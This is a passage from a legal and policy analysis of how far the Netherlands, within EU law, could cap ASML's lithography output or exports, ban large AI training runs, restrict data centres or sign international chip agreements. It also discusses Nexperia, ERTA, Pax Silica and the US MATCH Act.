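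The minister did not need permission from Brussels. He contacted Germany and the United Kingdom very early, because Nexperia has important factories there and he needed help supervising compliance, and he informed the Commission soon afterwards. He later reported broad European support. The case is good evidence that a Dutch government can intervene deeply in a single chip company at short notice. It is much weaker evidence that it could impose a cap on ASML, because the Nexperia order was meant to protect Europe's chip supply and a cap would reduce it.

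China did more than any court to end the minister's active role. On 4 October it began requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and the resulting shortages stopped production at some of Nexperia's customers. On 19 November, after talks in Beijing, Karremans suspended his order, which had been fully in force for about seven weeks. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive response to Chinese measures to restore the supply of chips. After the suspension, Nexperia still had to report any transfer of production resources or knowledge between its sites.

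The longer-lasting restrictions came from judges. Some of Nexperia's directors had asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to intervene, and in October 2025 it suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the shares under a trustee. In February 2026 it ordered an investigation and upheld the suspension, according to DutchNews.nl's *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). An advocate-general has since advised the Dutch Supreme Court to let five of the chamber's rulings stand, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*. But these rulings concern mismanagement, so they would not help against a well-run company that sold more machines than the government wanted.

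The dispute was still going on in November 2026. The Enterprise Chamber found that Wingtech and Nexperia's Chinese unit had undermined its earlier rulings and ordered them not to interfere with the company's normal business (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). Wingtech plans to contest the decision (Nieuws.nl, *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*, 2026). Court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a stake in Nexperia (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Dutch authority was effective at the headquarters in Nijmegen but much less so in China, where the local unit told customers that it could operate autonomously in 2026. ASML would be easier to control because it assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven.

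The affair also shows how a company might challenge a cap. A company can ask a court to review an order under the 1952 act, but the order stays in force during the review, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025). Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that Wingtech has threatened to claim up to $8 billion from the Dutch state, possibly through international arbitration. ASML could also seek compensation for a cap, because European human rights law protects property and the whole burden would fall on one company. Blocking 20 machines a year, at more than €200 million each, would cost it over €4 billion in sales.

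The legality of an output cap is the hardest of the three to predict. Parliament probably has the power to pass one, and under the Groenveld test it might not infringe Article 35. If a court did apply Article 35, the government would probably fail to justify the cap with the evidence available today. ASML and the Commission could challenge the cap, as could a chip factory in Ireland waiting for a machine, or a foreign supplier such as Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics.

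### A Dutch ban on large training runs

An act of parliament to cap AI training might forbid anyone to train a model in the Netherlands with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Companies could still sell models in the Netherlands that they had trained elsewhere.

The opening recital of the AI Act weighs against a Dutch cap on AI training. It describes the Act as "preventing Member States from imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use" of AI systems, unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Training is development, and no article authorises a national ban on it. The Act does let member states adopt stricter rules on some other subjects, such as remote biometric identification and the protection of workers, which suggests that the legislators meant to withhold permission elsewhere.

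However, a recital is introductory and has no binding force of its own. This one also refers to AI systems, whereas the ban would apply to models, which the Act treats separately. More importantly, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Training normally happens before then. The Dutch government could argue that the Act does not apply to training and so cannot prevent a member state from regulating it.

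That is a reasonable reading, but the Commission would have a good answer. The exclusion seems intended to keep research free from the Act's duties, not to let member states ban it. The Act also affects training before it is finished, because developers must notify the Commission of a model that will pass the threshold. If every member state could set its own ceiling, a developer might be allowed to train a model in one country but not in another, and the Union adopted the Act to prevent that kind of division.

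The government might also invoke national security. The Act excludes military and national security systems based on their purpose, so the exclusion would not cover a company training an ordinary chatbot. A broader clause in Article 2(3), which leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, is more promising. But the Court held in 2020, in a case about French and Belgian rules that made telecom companies store customer data, that a state imposing duties on private companies cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security.

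The Court did accept in that case that a serious and genuine threat to national security can justify far-reaching measures. A Dutch government with strong evidence that a particular kind of training run endangered the country would have an arguable defence. The Dutch security services' 2024 threat analysis would not provide that evidence, since it dealt mainly with people who use AI to do harm.

### The narrow way out in Article 114

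Article 114 TFEU, the main legal basis of the AI Act, contains a procedure for member states that want stricter rules than an EU law allows. Its paragraphs work as follows:

- Under paragraph 4, a state may keep an older national rule on grounds such as public security, public health or the environment.
- Under paragraph 5, it may introduce a new rule if new scientific evidence about the environment or working conditions reveals a problem specific to that state, which arose after the EU law.
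- Under paragraph 6, the Commission has six months to approve or reject the rule, and its silence counts as approval. It can take up to six months more in complex cases that pose no danger to human health.
- If the Commission approves, paragraph 7 requires it to consider at once whether to adapt the EU law itself.
- A state that raises a public health problem in a field that the Union has already harmonised can make the Commission look into it under paragraph 8.
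- Under paragraph 9, the Commission or another member state can go straight to the Court if it thinks a state is misusing these powers.
- Paragraph 10 concerns safeguard clauses in EU laws, which let states take provisional measures under EU supervision.

The Netherlands had no limit on AI training before the AI Act, so it has no older rule to keep. A new rule would have to concern the environment or working conditions and address a specifically Dutch problem, but the risk of losing control of an AI system meets neither condition.

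The Dutch government has tried this route before, with a better case. In 2005 it asked to introduce a stricter limit on soot from diesel vehicles, arguing that air pollution was especially bad in the densely populated Netherlands. It could measure that pollution street by street, but the Commission refused because it saw no specifically Dutch problem. The Court annulled the refusal in 2008 because the Commission had not properly considered recent Dutch data, but the annulment did not itself permit the stricter limit.

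The AI Act's safeguard procedures let national authorities act against a particular AI system on the market that presents a risk, but they do not allow a general ban on training.

If a court decided that training lies outside the AI Act, the ban would still have to respect the freedom to provide services across borders. The government would have to show that the ban protected people in the Netherlands, even though a developer could train the same model in Germany and sell it to Dutch customers. A directive on national technical rules would probably also require the government to send the draft law to the Commission and wait at least three months before adopting it. Courts refuse to enforce such rules against companies if the government has skipped this step.

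The ban is probably unlawful, though this is less certain than for the export quota, because Article 2(8) gives the government a real textual argument. A developer or a data centre company could challenge the ban, but no Dutch company is known to be planning a training run of this size. The Commission would be more likely to challenge it, and might well do so even if the ban had no practical effect, to discourage other governments from copying it.

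### Planning rules for data centres

A large training run needs a building, a permit and a lot of electricity, and Dutch authorities have considerable power over all three. In 2022, after a public row about a data centre that Meta wanted to build in Zeewolde, the national government stopped all but two municipalities in the north of the country from allowing new "hyperscale" data centres. The rule covers sites of more than 10 hectares with an electrical capacity of 70 megawatts or more.

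A rough calculation shows how this compares with a compute limit. Suppose that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, as in the training of Llama 3.1, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A site of 70 megawatts could then run 50,000 chips:

50,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

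A data centre just small enough to escape the rule could therefore complete the forbidden training run in two months, or less with newer chips. A limit of 10 megawatts would stretch the run to more than a year on the same assumptions. But it would stop many data centres that have nothing to do with AI training, and a developer could still spread the work over several sites.

Planning rules are easier to defend in court than a training ban, because land use is largely a national matter and the AI Act does not deal with it. But the Court held in 2018 that the EU's Services Directive applies to zoning rules, which must be necessary and proportionate. In that case, the town of Appingedam wanted to keep a shoe shop out of a retail park, and protecting the town centre was an acceptable aim. Saving scarce land and relieving an overloaded electricity grid should be acceptable too.

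If the minister said the aim was to slow down AI, a data centre company could argue that the government was using planning law for a purpose the law does not cover. The rule would then face many of the same objections as an explicit ban on training. A foreign government that wanted the Netherlands to keep out large training runs could rely on planning law only while land and electricity were scarce enough to justify the restrictions.

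## Whether the Netherlands could sign a chip agreement on its own

A Dutch law capping exports or AI training would probably be unlawful, while a cap on ASML's production is more likely to be lawful. But even where a member state may still regulate a subject at home, EU law can forbid it to sign a treaty on that subject. Whether the Netherlands could sign a chip agreement alone depends mainly on what the agreement contains and whether it is legally binding.

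### The ERTA judgment

Only the Union can conclude trade agreements, because the common commercial policy is one of its exclusive powers. On most other subjects, a member state cannot sign an agreement on its own if it could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The Court of Justice established this rule in the 1971 ERTA case, which concerned an agreement on lorry drivers' working conditions.

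In 1969 the European Community adopted a regulation on drivers' working hours and rest periods. Its six members were also negotiating a European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA) with other countries on the same subject, and in March 1970 they decided in the Council to conclude it themselves. The Commission took the Council to court, arguing that concluding the agreement was now the Community's job.

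The treaty then in force did not expressly give the Community power to make transport agreements, but the Court of Justice held on 31 March 1971 (case 22/70) that this power could follow from the Community's own legislation. Once the Community had adopted common rules, its members could no longer take on obligations towards non-member countries that affected those rules, whether separately or together. The Commission still lost the case, because talks on the transport agreement at issue had begun years before the Community adopted those rules, and a late change of negotiators might have made them fail.

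Article 3(2) TFEU now codifies the principle. It gives the Union exclusive power to conclude an agreement if an EU law provides for it, if the Union needs it to exercise an internal power, or if it may affect common rules or alter their scope. The Court reads the last of these grounds, the ERTA rule, broadly. A treaty can affect EU rules without contradicting them if those rules already cover most of its subject. Member states have more room where EU law and the treaty both set only minimum standards, because a state that meets the stricter standard complies with both. The Court accepted this in 1993 for parts of a convention on chemicals in the workplace.

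The Netherlands has lost a case of this kind, over its 1992 agreement with the United States to open up air travel between the two countries. In April 2007 the Court ruled that parts of their arrangements, including those on fares and computer reservation systems, breached EU law. The agreement was almost 15 years old by then, so an unlawful promise can last a long time in practice. It is still a poor basis for a limit on chips, because the Netherlands might remain bound towards Washington while EU law required it to end the agreement. Under the law of treaties, a state can rarely escape a treaty by arguing that its own rules did not allow it to sign.

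### A chip treaty in parts

Many treaties involve both Union and national powers. The Union and its member states usually both sign such a treaty, which makes it a mixed agreement. Each state then ratifies it under its own rules, which gives the Netherlands a veto that it lacks over a pure trade agreement. In April 2016, Dutch voters rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum, though all the other member states had ratified it. The Dutch parliament approved the agreement only in 2017, after EU leaders had adopted a decision to meet some of the Dutch objections.

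Suppose the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and South Korea negotiated a treaty to slow the growth of computing power for AI. Its parts would fall under different powers:

| Part of the treaty | Main subject | Who could probably conclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on exports of EUV machines | Trade | The Union |
| Licence requirement for machines outside Annex I | Trade | The Union, or the Netherlands with its permission |
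| Output cap on lithography machines | Industry and the internal market | The Union and the member states together |
| Cap on civilian AI training | AI rules | Probably the Union |
| Inspection of military data centres | National security | The member states |

The Court looks at a treaty's main purpose and content. If the treaty essentially governs trade and affects it directly, the Union can conclude it alone, even if it has minor provisions on other subjects. The output cap is the least certain entry in the table, because nearly all the machines it would stop from being made would have been exported. Under the Werner judgment, the export quota would still be trade policy even if its purpose were security.

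The licence requirement looks like the easiest part for the Netherlands to promise. Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets it adopt such a requirement, but does not clearly let it commit to another country to keep one. If the Netherlands promised Washington to assess every sale of a certain DUV machine individually, and the EU later moved that machine to Annex I and allowed its export to Japan under a general licence, the Dutch promise would conflict with EU law.

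When a treaty concerns trade policy but admits only states, the Union can authorise its members to sign. The UN Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is one such treaty. The Council authorised the member states to ratify it in the Union's interest, and the Netherlands did so in December 2014. The Netherlands could join a chip treaty that admitted only states in the same way, but it would need the Council's agreement first.

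### Sweden's proposal to ban PFOS

A member state has a duty of sincere cooperation under Article 4(3) TEU, even where it has kept the power to act abroad. It must help the Union carry out its tasks and avoid anything that could jeopardise the Union's objectives. The leading example is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v Sweden* (C-246/07, 2010), which concerned the industrial chemical PFOS.

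The Union and all its member states were parties to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting pollutants worldwide. In March 2005 the Council recommended that they consider proposing up to three more substances for the convention, preferably ones that a regional agreement already covered. That agreement did not cover PFOS. On 6 July a Council working party postponed the choice of further substances. Eight days later, Sweden alone proposed adding PFOS to the convention.

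Sweden argued that no EU decision prevented its proposal. The Netherlands intervened in support of Sweden, arguing that loyalty to the Union did not bar member states from all independent action on the environment, where the treaty expressly gave them powers. The Court disagreed, finding that the member states had a common strategy not to propose PFOS yet, partly for economic reasons, even though the Council had adopted no formal decision.

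If the parties to the convention approved Sweden's proposal, the ban could also bind the Union. The Union did not have enough votes to block the listing. It could opt out within a year, but only with some legal uncertainty. Under the convention's rules, the Union and its member states could not both vote, so either Sweden or the Union would have had to abstain. The Court concluded that Sweden had broken its duty by leaving the common strategy, which was likely to weaken the Union's negotiating position.

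### Would a Dutch offer be comparable?

An offer to add a machine to the Dutch control list would differ from Sweden's proposal in two ways. First, the EU has no common strategy against such lists, and in 2024 the member states insisted in the Council that national controls remain theirs. Second, the offer would bind the Netherlands but not the Union. China might retaliate against the whole EU, but the consequences the Court relied on in Sweden's case were legal ones, within a treaty to which the Union belonged.

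An offer to sign a binding export quota would be worse than what Sweden did, because export quotas fall under trade policy, where the Union has exclusive power, whereas the Commission had accepted that Sweden was acting in an area of shared power. A closer precedent is a 2009 judgment against Greece, which had sent the International Maritime Organization a proposal on checking ship and port security. The Union had exclusive power over the subject, so the Court held that Greece should not have acted alone, even though the Union was not a member of the organisation.

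That judgment could cause trouble for Dutch proposals in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where the Union is not a member either. But the Dual-Use Regulation relies on commitments that member states accept there, so the Commission could hardly object to their taking part. It would have a better case if the member states had agreed a common position and the Netherlands then departed from it.

Academic lawyers disagree about how far the duty reaches. Delgado Casteleiro and Larik argue in *The Duty to Remain Silent* that the Court has in practice turned the duty into a strict ban on acting, which falls mainly on the member states. Van Zeben (2017) reads the Swedish case more narrowly and ties Sweden's breach to its consequences for the Union. The narrower reading fits the judgment better, since much of the Court's reasoning concerns the convention's voting rules. It would leave the Netherlands free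 to discuss limits on ASML's machines with other governments as long as no common EU position existed.

This freedom would shrink if the EU decided to negotiate a treaty on the subject. The Court also held that once the Council has authorised the Commission to negotiate a treaty, member states must at least cooperate closely with the EU institutions, and may have to refrain from acting. A Dutch cabinet would therefore have more room to make an offer before the Commission had a mandate than after.

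### What governments still arrange themselves

The Dutch government told parliament in June 2026 that it is in constant contact about export controls with other countries that have the technology, both bilaterally and through groups such as Wassenaar. It added that each country ultimately decides which controls it needs for its national security.

The best-known result is an understanding with the United States and Japan. In late January 2023, after talks in Washington, news organisations reported that the three governments had agreed to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. They published no text. ASML said soon afterwards that it understood the governments had taken steps towards an agreement. Japan extended its controls to 23 kinds of equipment from July, and the Dutch order on immersion DUV machines took effect in September.

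This arrangement avoided the ERTA problem because, as far as is publicly known, it contained no binding obligations. Each country changed its own law, which Article 9 allowed the Netherlands to do. It was also quick, as the Dutch order came about five months after the talks. But outsiders cannot check what the governments promised, and no court can enforce it. The arrangement also did not stop the United States from extending its controls to older ASML machines in October 2023. An understanding of this kind can produce parallel licence requirements, but it would be a weak basis for a worldwide cap, because each government would need to be able to see that the others were complying.

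Governments can also sign political declarations, such as the one on AI safety at Bletchley Park. EU law restricts the Commission more than it restricts member states in signing such non-binding texts. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland, because the Commission had not asked the Council first.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, when trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was in Washington, Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML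 export curbs*.

The declaration, which appears in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, contains no quotas or deadlines, and describes what the signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend". In the passage closest to export controls, they say it is important to coordinate how they enforce policies protecting sensitive technologies. Most of the text concerns investment, growth and reliable suppliers, so the Netherlands has agreed to help the chip industry expand rather than to limit it.

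In a statement to the Council, the Commission called the declaration "not legally binding" and said that joining it would not affect the division of powers or export controls under the Dual-Use Regulation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Commission also promised to seek the Council's guidance regularly. France had wanted clearer guarantees about the Council's role, and some governments feared that the United States would try to divide the Union.

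The member states' ambassadors approved EU participation on 3 June without discussion, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026) reports. A Commission spokesperson later called the Council's mandate "crucial", according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The Commission signed for the EU on the same day that Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands.

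Nothing in the statements cited here suggests that the Netherlands had to wait for the EU before joining Pax Silica. Several EU capitals had already moved ahead on their own, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* reports that the Dutch government signalled early that it wanted to join but held off until the EU was on board. Sjoerdsma said it was of "crucial importance" to join in coordination with European partners. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) says the EU's membership matters partly because of the EU's major role in technological leadership.

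If the Netherlands waited six months for other countries to join it before signing a text without obligations, it seems unlikely to act alone in signing a binding limit on ASML, its most valuable company. However, it lost very little by waiting in that case, and in 2023, when Washington was pressing for controls on ASML, the Dutch government did act without a common EU decision.

### The Council of Europe convention on AI

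The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding treaty on AI, which obliges its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed it. Neither the Netherlands nor any other EU member state has signed, according to the entry *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. The EU itself signed on 5 September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026. Under Article 216 TFEU, agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states.

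When the Commission asked for a mandate to negotiate the whole treaty, the Dutch cabinet argued instead for a mixed agreement, with the Netherlands as a party. In its *Aanbeveling onderhandelingsmandaat voor de Europese Commissie over het AI-verdrag* (2022), the cabinet accepted that the Commission should negotiate the parts overlapping with the planned AI Act. But it thought provisions on human rights, law enforcement and national security might fall outside the Union's exclusive powers. It also feared a full mandate would set a precedent for other negotiations and stop the Netherlands from seeking its own allies in the Council of Europe.

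The mandate of November 2022 was limited to subjects within the Union's exclusive powers. In answers of June 2023, published by the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet explained that under it the member states agreed a position together and the Commission presented it. Dutch negotiators still attended and could defend their own points, but only if these were consistent with the common position. The cabinet had come to see this as an advantage, because the EU's weight strengthened the Dutch position.

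When the Council voted in August 2024 on signing the treaty, 24 governments were in favour and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024), which does not name the three. Portugal declared that some of the subjects, particularly those that the AI Act excludes, were shared powers and outside the ERTA rule. France was more concerned about votes and wanted the member states to be able to join if the Union did not receive 27 votes in the body that supervises the treaty.

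*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) sets out the final legal reasoning. The AI Act largely harmonises the rules for AI systems, and the convention overlaps with it to a large extent, so the convention may affect common rules within the meaning of Article 3(2). The Council concluded that "only the Union should become a party", so the Dutch cabinet lost the argument about a mixed agreement. If the Union does not get its 27 votes, the Commission should propose empowering the member states to join as well.

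### What this means for a cap on AI training

The Commission could use the same reasoning for a treaty capping AI training. The AI Act already has rules for the most capable models and a threshold based on training compute, so a treaty banning training above a higher threshold would cover much the same companies.

As with a national ban, the Dutch government could answer that the Act does not regulate most training. The EU Council described the Act's harmonised rules as covering the sale and use of AI systems, not their training. This is a fair point, but the Council of Europe convention also covers the development of AI, and the EU Council still concluded that the Union had exclusive power over the whole convention. The Dutch government would have to explain why a training cap is different.

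National security offers a better argument. The convention excludes activities that protect national security interests, which made it easier for the Union to join alone. A training cap with the same exclusion would be of limited use, because a government could move a forbidden training run into a military laboratory. If the treaty covered such laboratories, it would extend to national security, which remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the member states would probably have to become parties too. The Council left room for this by stating that the division of powers must be assessed separately for each future AI agreement.

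### Forms a Dutch commitment could take

The Dutch government could commit itself in several ways, which need very different approval:

| Form | What it could cover | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing policy | How officials assess applications for listed machines | The Dutch cabinet |
| National control list | Licences for machines outside Annex I | The Dutch minister, who must notify the Commission |
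| Informal understanding | Parallel controls in several countries | The cabinets involved |
| Political declaration | Shared aims | The Dutch cabinet; the Council too, if the Commission signs for the EU |
| National treaty authorised by the Union | Subjects for which the Union gives permission | The Union and the Dutch parliament |
| Union treaty | Export quotas and probably civilian AI training | The Council and the European Parliament |
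| Mixed treaty | All of these subjects, and military facilities | The Council, the European Parliament and every member state |

A licensing policy is the easiest to adopt, but it could not contain a fixed number. In answers to parliament in 2026, the Dutch government said that the Dual-Use Regulation requires it to keep its policy neutral between countries and judge each application on its merits, and that export control is not an export ban.

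Article 91 of the Dutch constitution requires parliament to approve binding treaties, with a few exceptions. Approval can be tacit if neither chamber asks for an explicit vote in time. Informal understandings and political declarations do not need parliamentary approval, so a cabinet can quickly make them or abandon those made by its predecessor.

The Council generally decides on Union trade or AI treaties by qualified majority, so other governments could outvote the Netherlands on a limit that mostly affected ASML. The European Parliament must usually consent too. Parliament approved the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*.

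A mixed treaty would suit a comprehensive limit best, but ratification could take years. The Union can shorten the wait by provisionally applying the parts within its own powers. It did this with most of its trade agreement with Canada in September 2017, almost five years before the Dutch Senate approved it. An export quota on EUV machines could likewise take effect while national parliaments were still debating whether to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

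## What the dispute over the US MATCH Act shows about Dutch freedom to act

The legal power to set export controls matters less if another government can override the result. In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats in the American Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would put American controls on Dutch chipmaking machines if the Netherlands did not tighten its own. The dispute over the bill tests how much freedom the Dutch government has in practice, although it concerns sales to China rather than a worldwide limit.

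### A deadline of 150 days

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would have the departments of Commerce and State begin by negotiating with "allied supplier countries", the friendly countries that make the equipment, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. Each country would have to refuse every licence to sell or service the listed machines in China, except at existing factories that foreign companies own and run. It would also have to refuse exports of a much wider range of items to China's advanced chip factories and to companies such as Huawei.

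The list of machines must include all immersion DUV lithography machines. Dutch officials now judge each licence application for these machines separately, and the bill would replace that judgement with automatic refusal.

| Days after the bill becomes law | What the American departments must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start negotiating with allies |
| 60 | Send Congress a list of the machines and Chinese factories concerned |
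| 90 | Brief Congress on the negotiations |
| 150 | Certify for each ally that it has matched the controls, or that diplomacy has failed |
| Up to 240 | Same, after a single waiver for an ally that is taking verifiable steps |

If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's machines. It could lift them once the country adopted equivalent controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own. If a Dutch cabinet complied, a later cabinet could not relax the policy without bringing the American controls back. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) works in much the same way but would expire after five years.

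### How American law reaches a machine from Veldhoven

American export rules can apply to products made abroad. Such a product normally comes under them when sent to China if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a product with no American parts can also be covered if its maker used certain American technology or software, or factory equipment based on either. ASML's machines could fall under the rules through either test. For instance, ASML makes light sources in San Diego at Cymer, a company it bought in 2013.

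The United States has used this reach against ASML before. In October 2023 it lowered the 25% threshold to zero for the less precise immersion machines if they were going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. The Dutch government added these machines to its own control list in September 2024, and ASML announced that it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences. The Dutch government regained the power to decide on these licences by adopting a control that the United States wanted. When the United States introduced broader rules on chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

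The MATCH Act would make such exemptions depend on matching American policy by a deadline. It would cover foreign products that have any American content or contain a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so ASML could not avoid the Act's reach by replacing its Californian parts with European ones.

American officials cannot physically stop a shipment in Veldhoven, but they can fine ASML, which has factories and important customers in the United States, or cut off its supply of American parts. The Senate bill explicitly allows the Commerce Department to forbid the use of essential American components in machines bound for China, instead of claiming jurisdiction over the whole machine. The result for ASML could be the same, but the Dutch would find a ban on components harder to criticise on legal grounds, because governments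 routinely attach conditions to exports from their own territory, as Dutch officials do with licences.

### The bill's progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. In July its supporters planned to attach it, along with two bills on AI chips, to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks' office, reported that leading senators broadly supported the plan but that the technology industry strongly opposed all three bills.

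Support for the bill grew in November after a controversy about Nvidia's chief executive and China, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML had no part in that controversy, so events outside Dutch control improved the bill's chances. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to include them in the defence bill, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

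Congress had not yet passed the package. In remarks his office released on 6 December, Banks urged the Senate to pass it without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

Negotiators had also softened the rules on servicing. According to Faisal, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the original bill would have required the United States to refuse it. The change could save ASML a lot of business, but it does little to address the Dutch objection in principle, because the company would still have to ask Washington.

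### The sponsors' case

Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's main Senate sponsor, called existing American controls "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that China easily gets around. These restrictions name particular companies, so a named chipmaker can buy through a subsidiary or a front company. A ban covering all of China would make identifying the real buyer much less important.

The sponsors also consider the present situation unfair. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) argues that American controls are stricter than those of allies, and that foreign companies sell China the tools and servicing that American companies may not. The sponsors want a "level playing field". This argument is strong for machines that deposit or etch materials, where American, Japanese and Dutch companies compete. It is weaker for immersion lithography, where ASML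 is not taking sales from American companies because none of them makes these machines.

Their security argument covers lithography too. A Chinese factory needs every step of the process to work, so the United States gains less from withholding its own tools while ASML supplies the lithography. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, said that China cannot make its own chips without these machines and probably won't be able to "for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). He exaggerated the first point, since China makes large numbers of less advanced chips, but its lithography industry is small. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a Washington think tank analysis critical of the bill, says Chinese lithography production covers about 1% of the country's needs.

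The sponsors deny that they are abandoning diplomacy. The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as the best and most sustainable way to align controls, and provides for incentives as well as deadlines. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported "partnering with our allies first and imposing extraterritorial controls second". But an ally negotiating under such a deadline knows that if it refuses, the United States will impose the controls.

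### The Dutch case

The Dutch foreign ministry said in November that each country should set its own export rules. Stanciuc reports that a spokesperson told Politico that measures that reach across borders conflict with this principle and "are unacceptable between partners". The government formally rejected the MATCH Act because of sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

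Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma had made a more practical argument in Washington in June, during the second visit by Dutch ministers about the bill in a short time. He said export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). This is plausible because American officials need Dutch customs and intelligence services to catch violations inside the Netherlands, and a resentful partner may make less effort. Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration on the same trip, which suggests he objected to coercion, not to working with the Americans on chips.

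He also called the matter the core of the Dutch economy and "a matter for us to decide". ASML earned €27 billion in China over the previous three years, and China accounted for between 26% and 36% of its revenue each year, according to NL Times. Estimates of the sales ASML would lose under the bill run as high as $9 billion (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)), which would be most of what it expects to sell in China in 2026.

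ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese competitors to build their own machines faster. CSIS makes the same argument, noting that China already wants its chip factories to buy at least half their equipment at home. The objection is reasonable, but China has been trying to replace foreign machines for years and would be unlikely to stop if the bill failed. The Dutch government's own controls on immersion machines carry the same risk.

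Trust between the two governments was already under strain. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, accused ASML of getting around the controls, saying that one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied this.

On 26 November Sjoerdsma told the Tweede Kamer that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. He said the bill might still fail, but the cabinet was preparing for it to pass.

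The Tweede Kamer sent Congress its own letter. On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would also send one. He called the bill extremely unwise and, given existing rules and agreements, unnecessary (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). A letter from a foreign government has no legal force, but by then the decision was up to Congress.

### Looking to Europe for support

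In the November debate, Sjoerdsma said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole Union. Jetten spoke of solidarity from several European countries, without naming them in the remarks Nieuws.nl published, and said Europe should be able to decide its own economic future. The tone had changed notably since Sjoerdsma's "for us to decide" in June, and even more since 2022, when Schreinemacher refused to bundle ASML's technology with other European interests.

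Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, supported the Dutch position in early December. He said allies should agree export restrictions through consultation and not impose them unilaterally, according to IO+. Jetten, Sjoerdsma and Šefčovič did not threaten countermeasures in these statements. If the Netherlands wanted them, it would have to persuade other governments, including France and Germany, whose votes carry the most weight in the Council.

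The Netherlands could not retaliate with tariffs or import restrictions on its own, because only the EU can impose them. Withholding EUV machines from American chip factories would be the most painful Dutch response, but the EU's general licence EU001 probably already permits those exports, and the Dual-Use Regulation does not allow national controls meant to punish another government. The Dutch government could tax American digital services, since taxation is largely a national matter, but such a tax would have little to do with lithography.

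### The blocking statute

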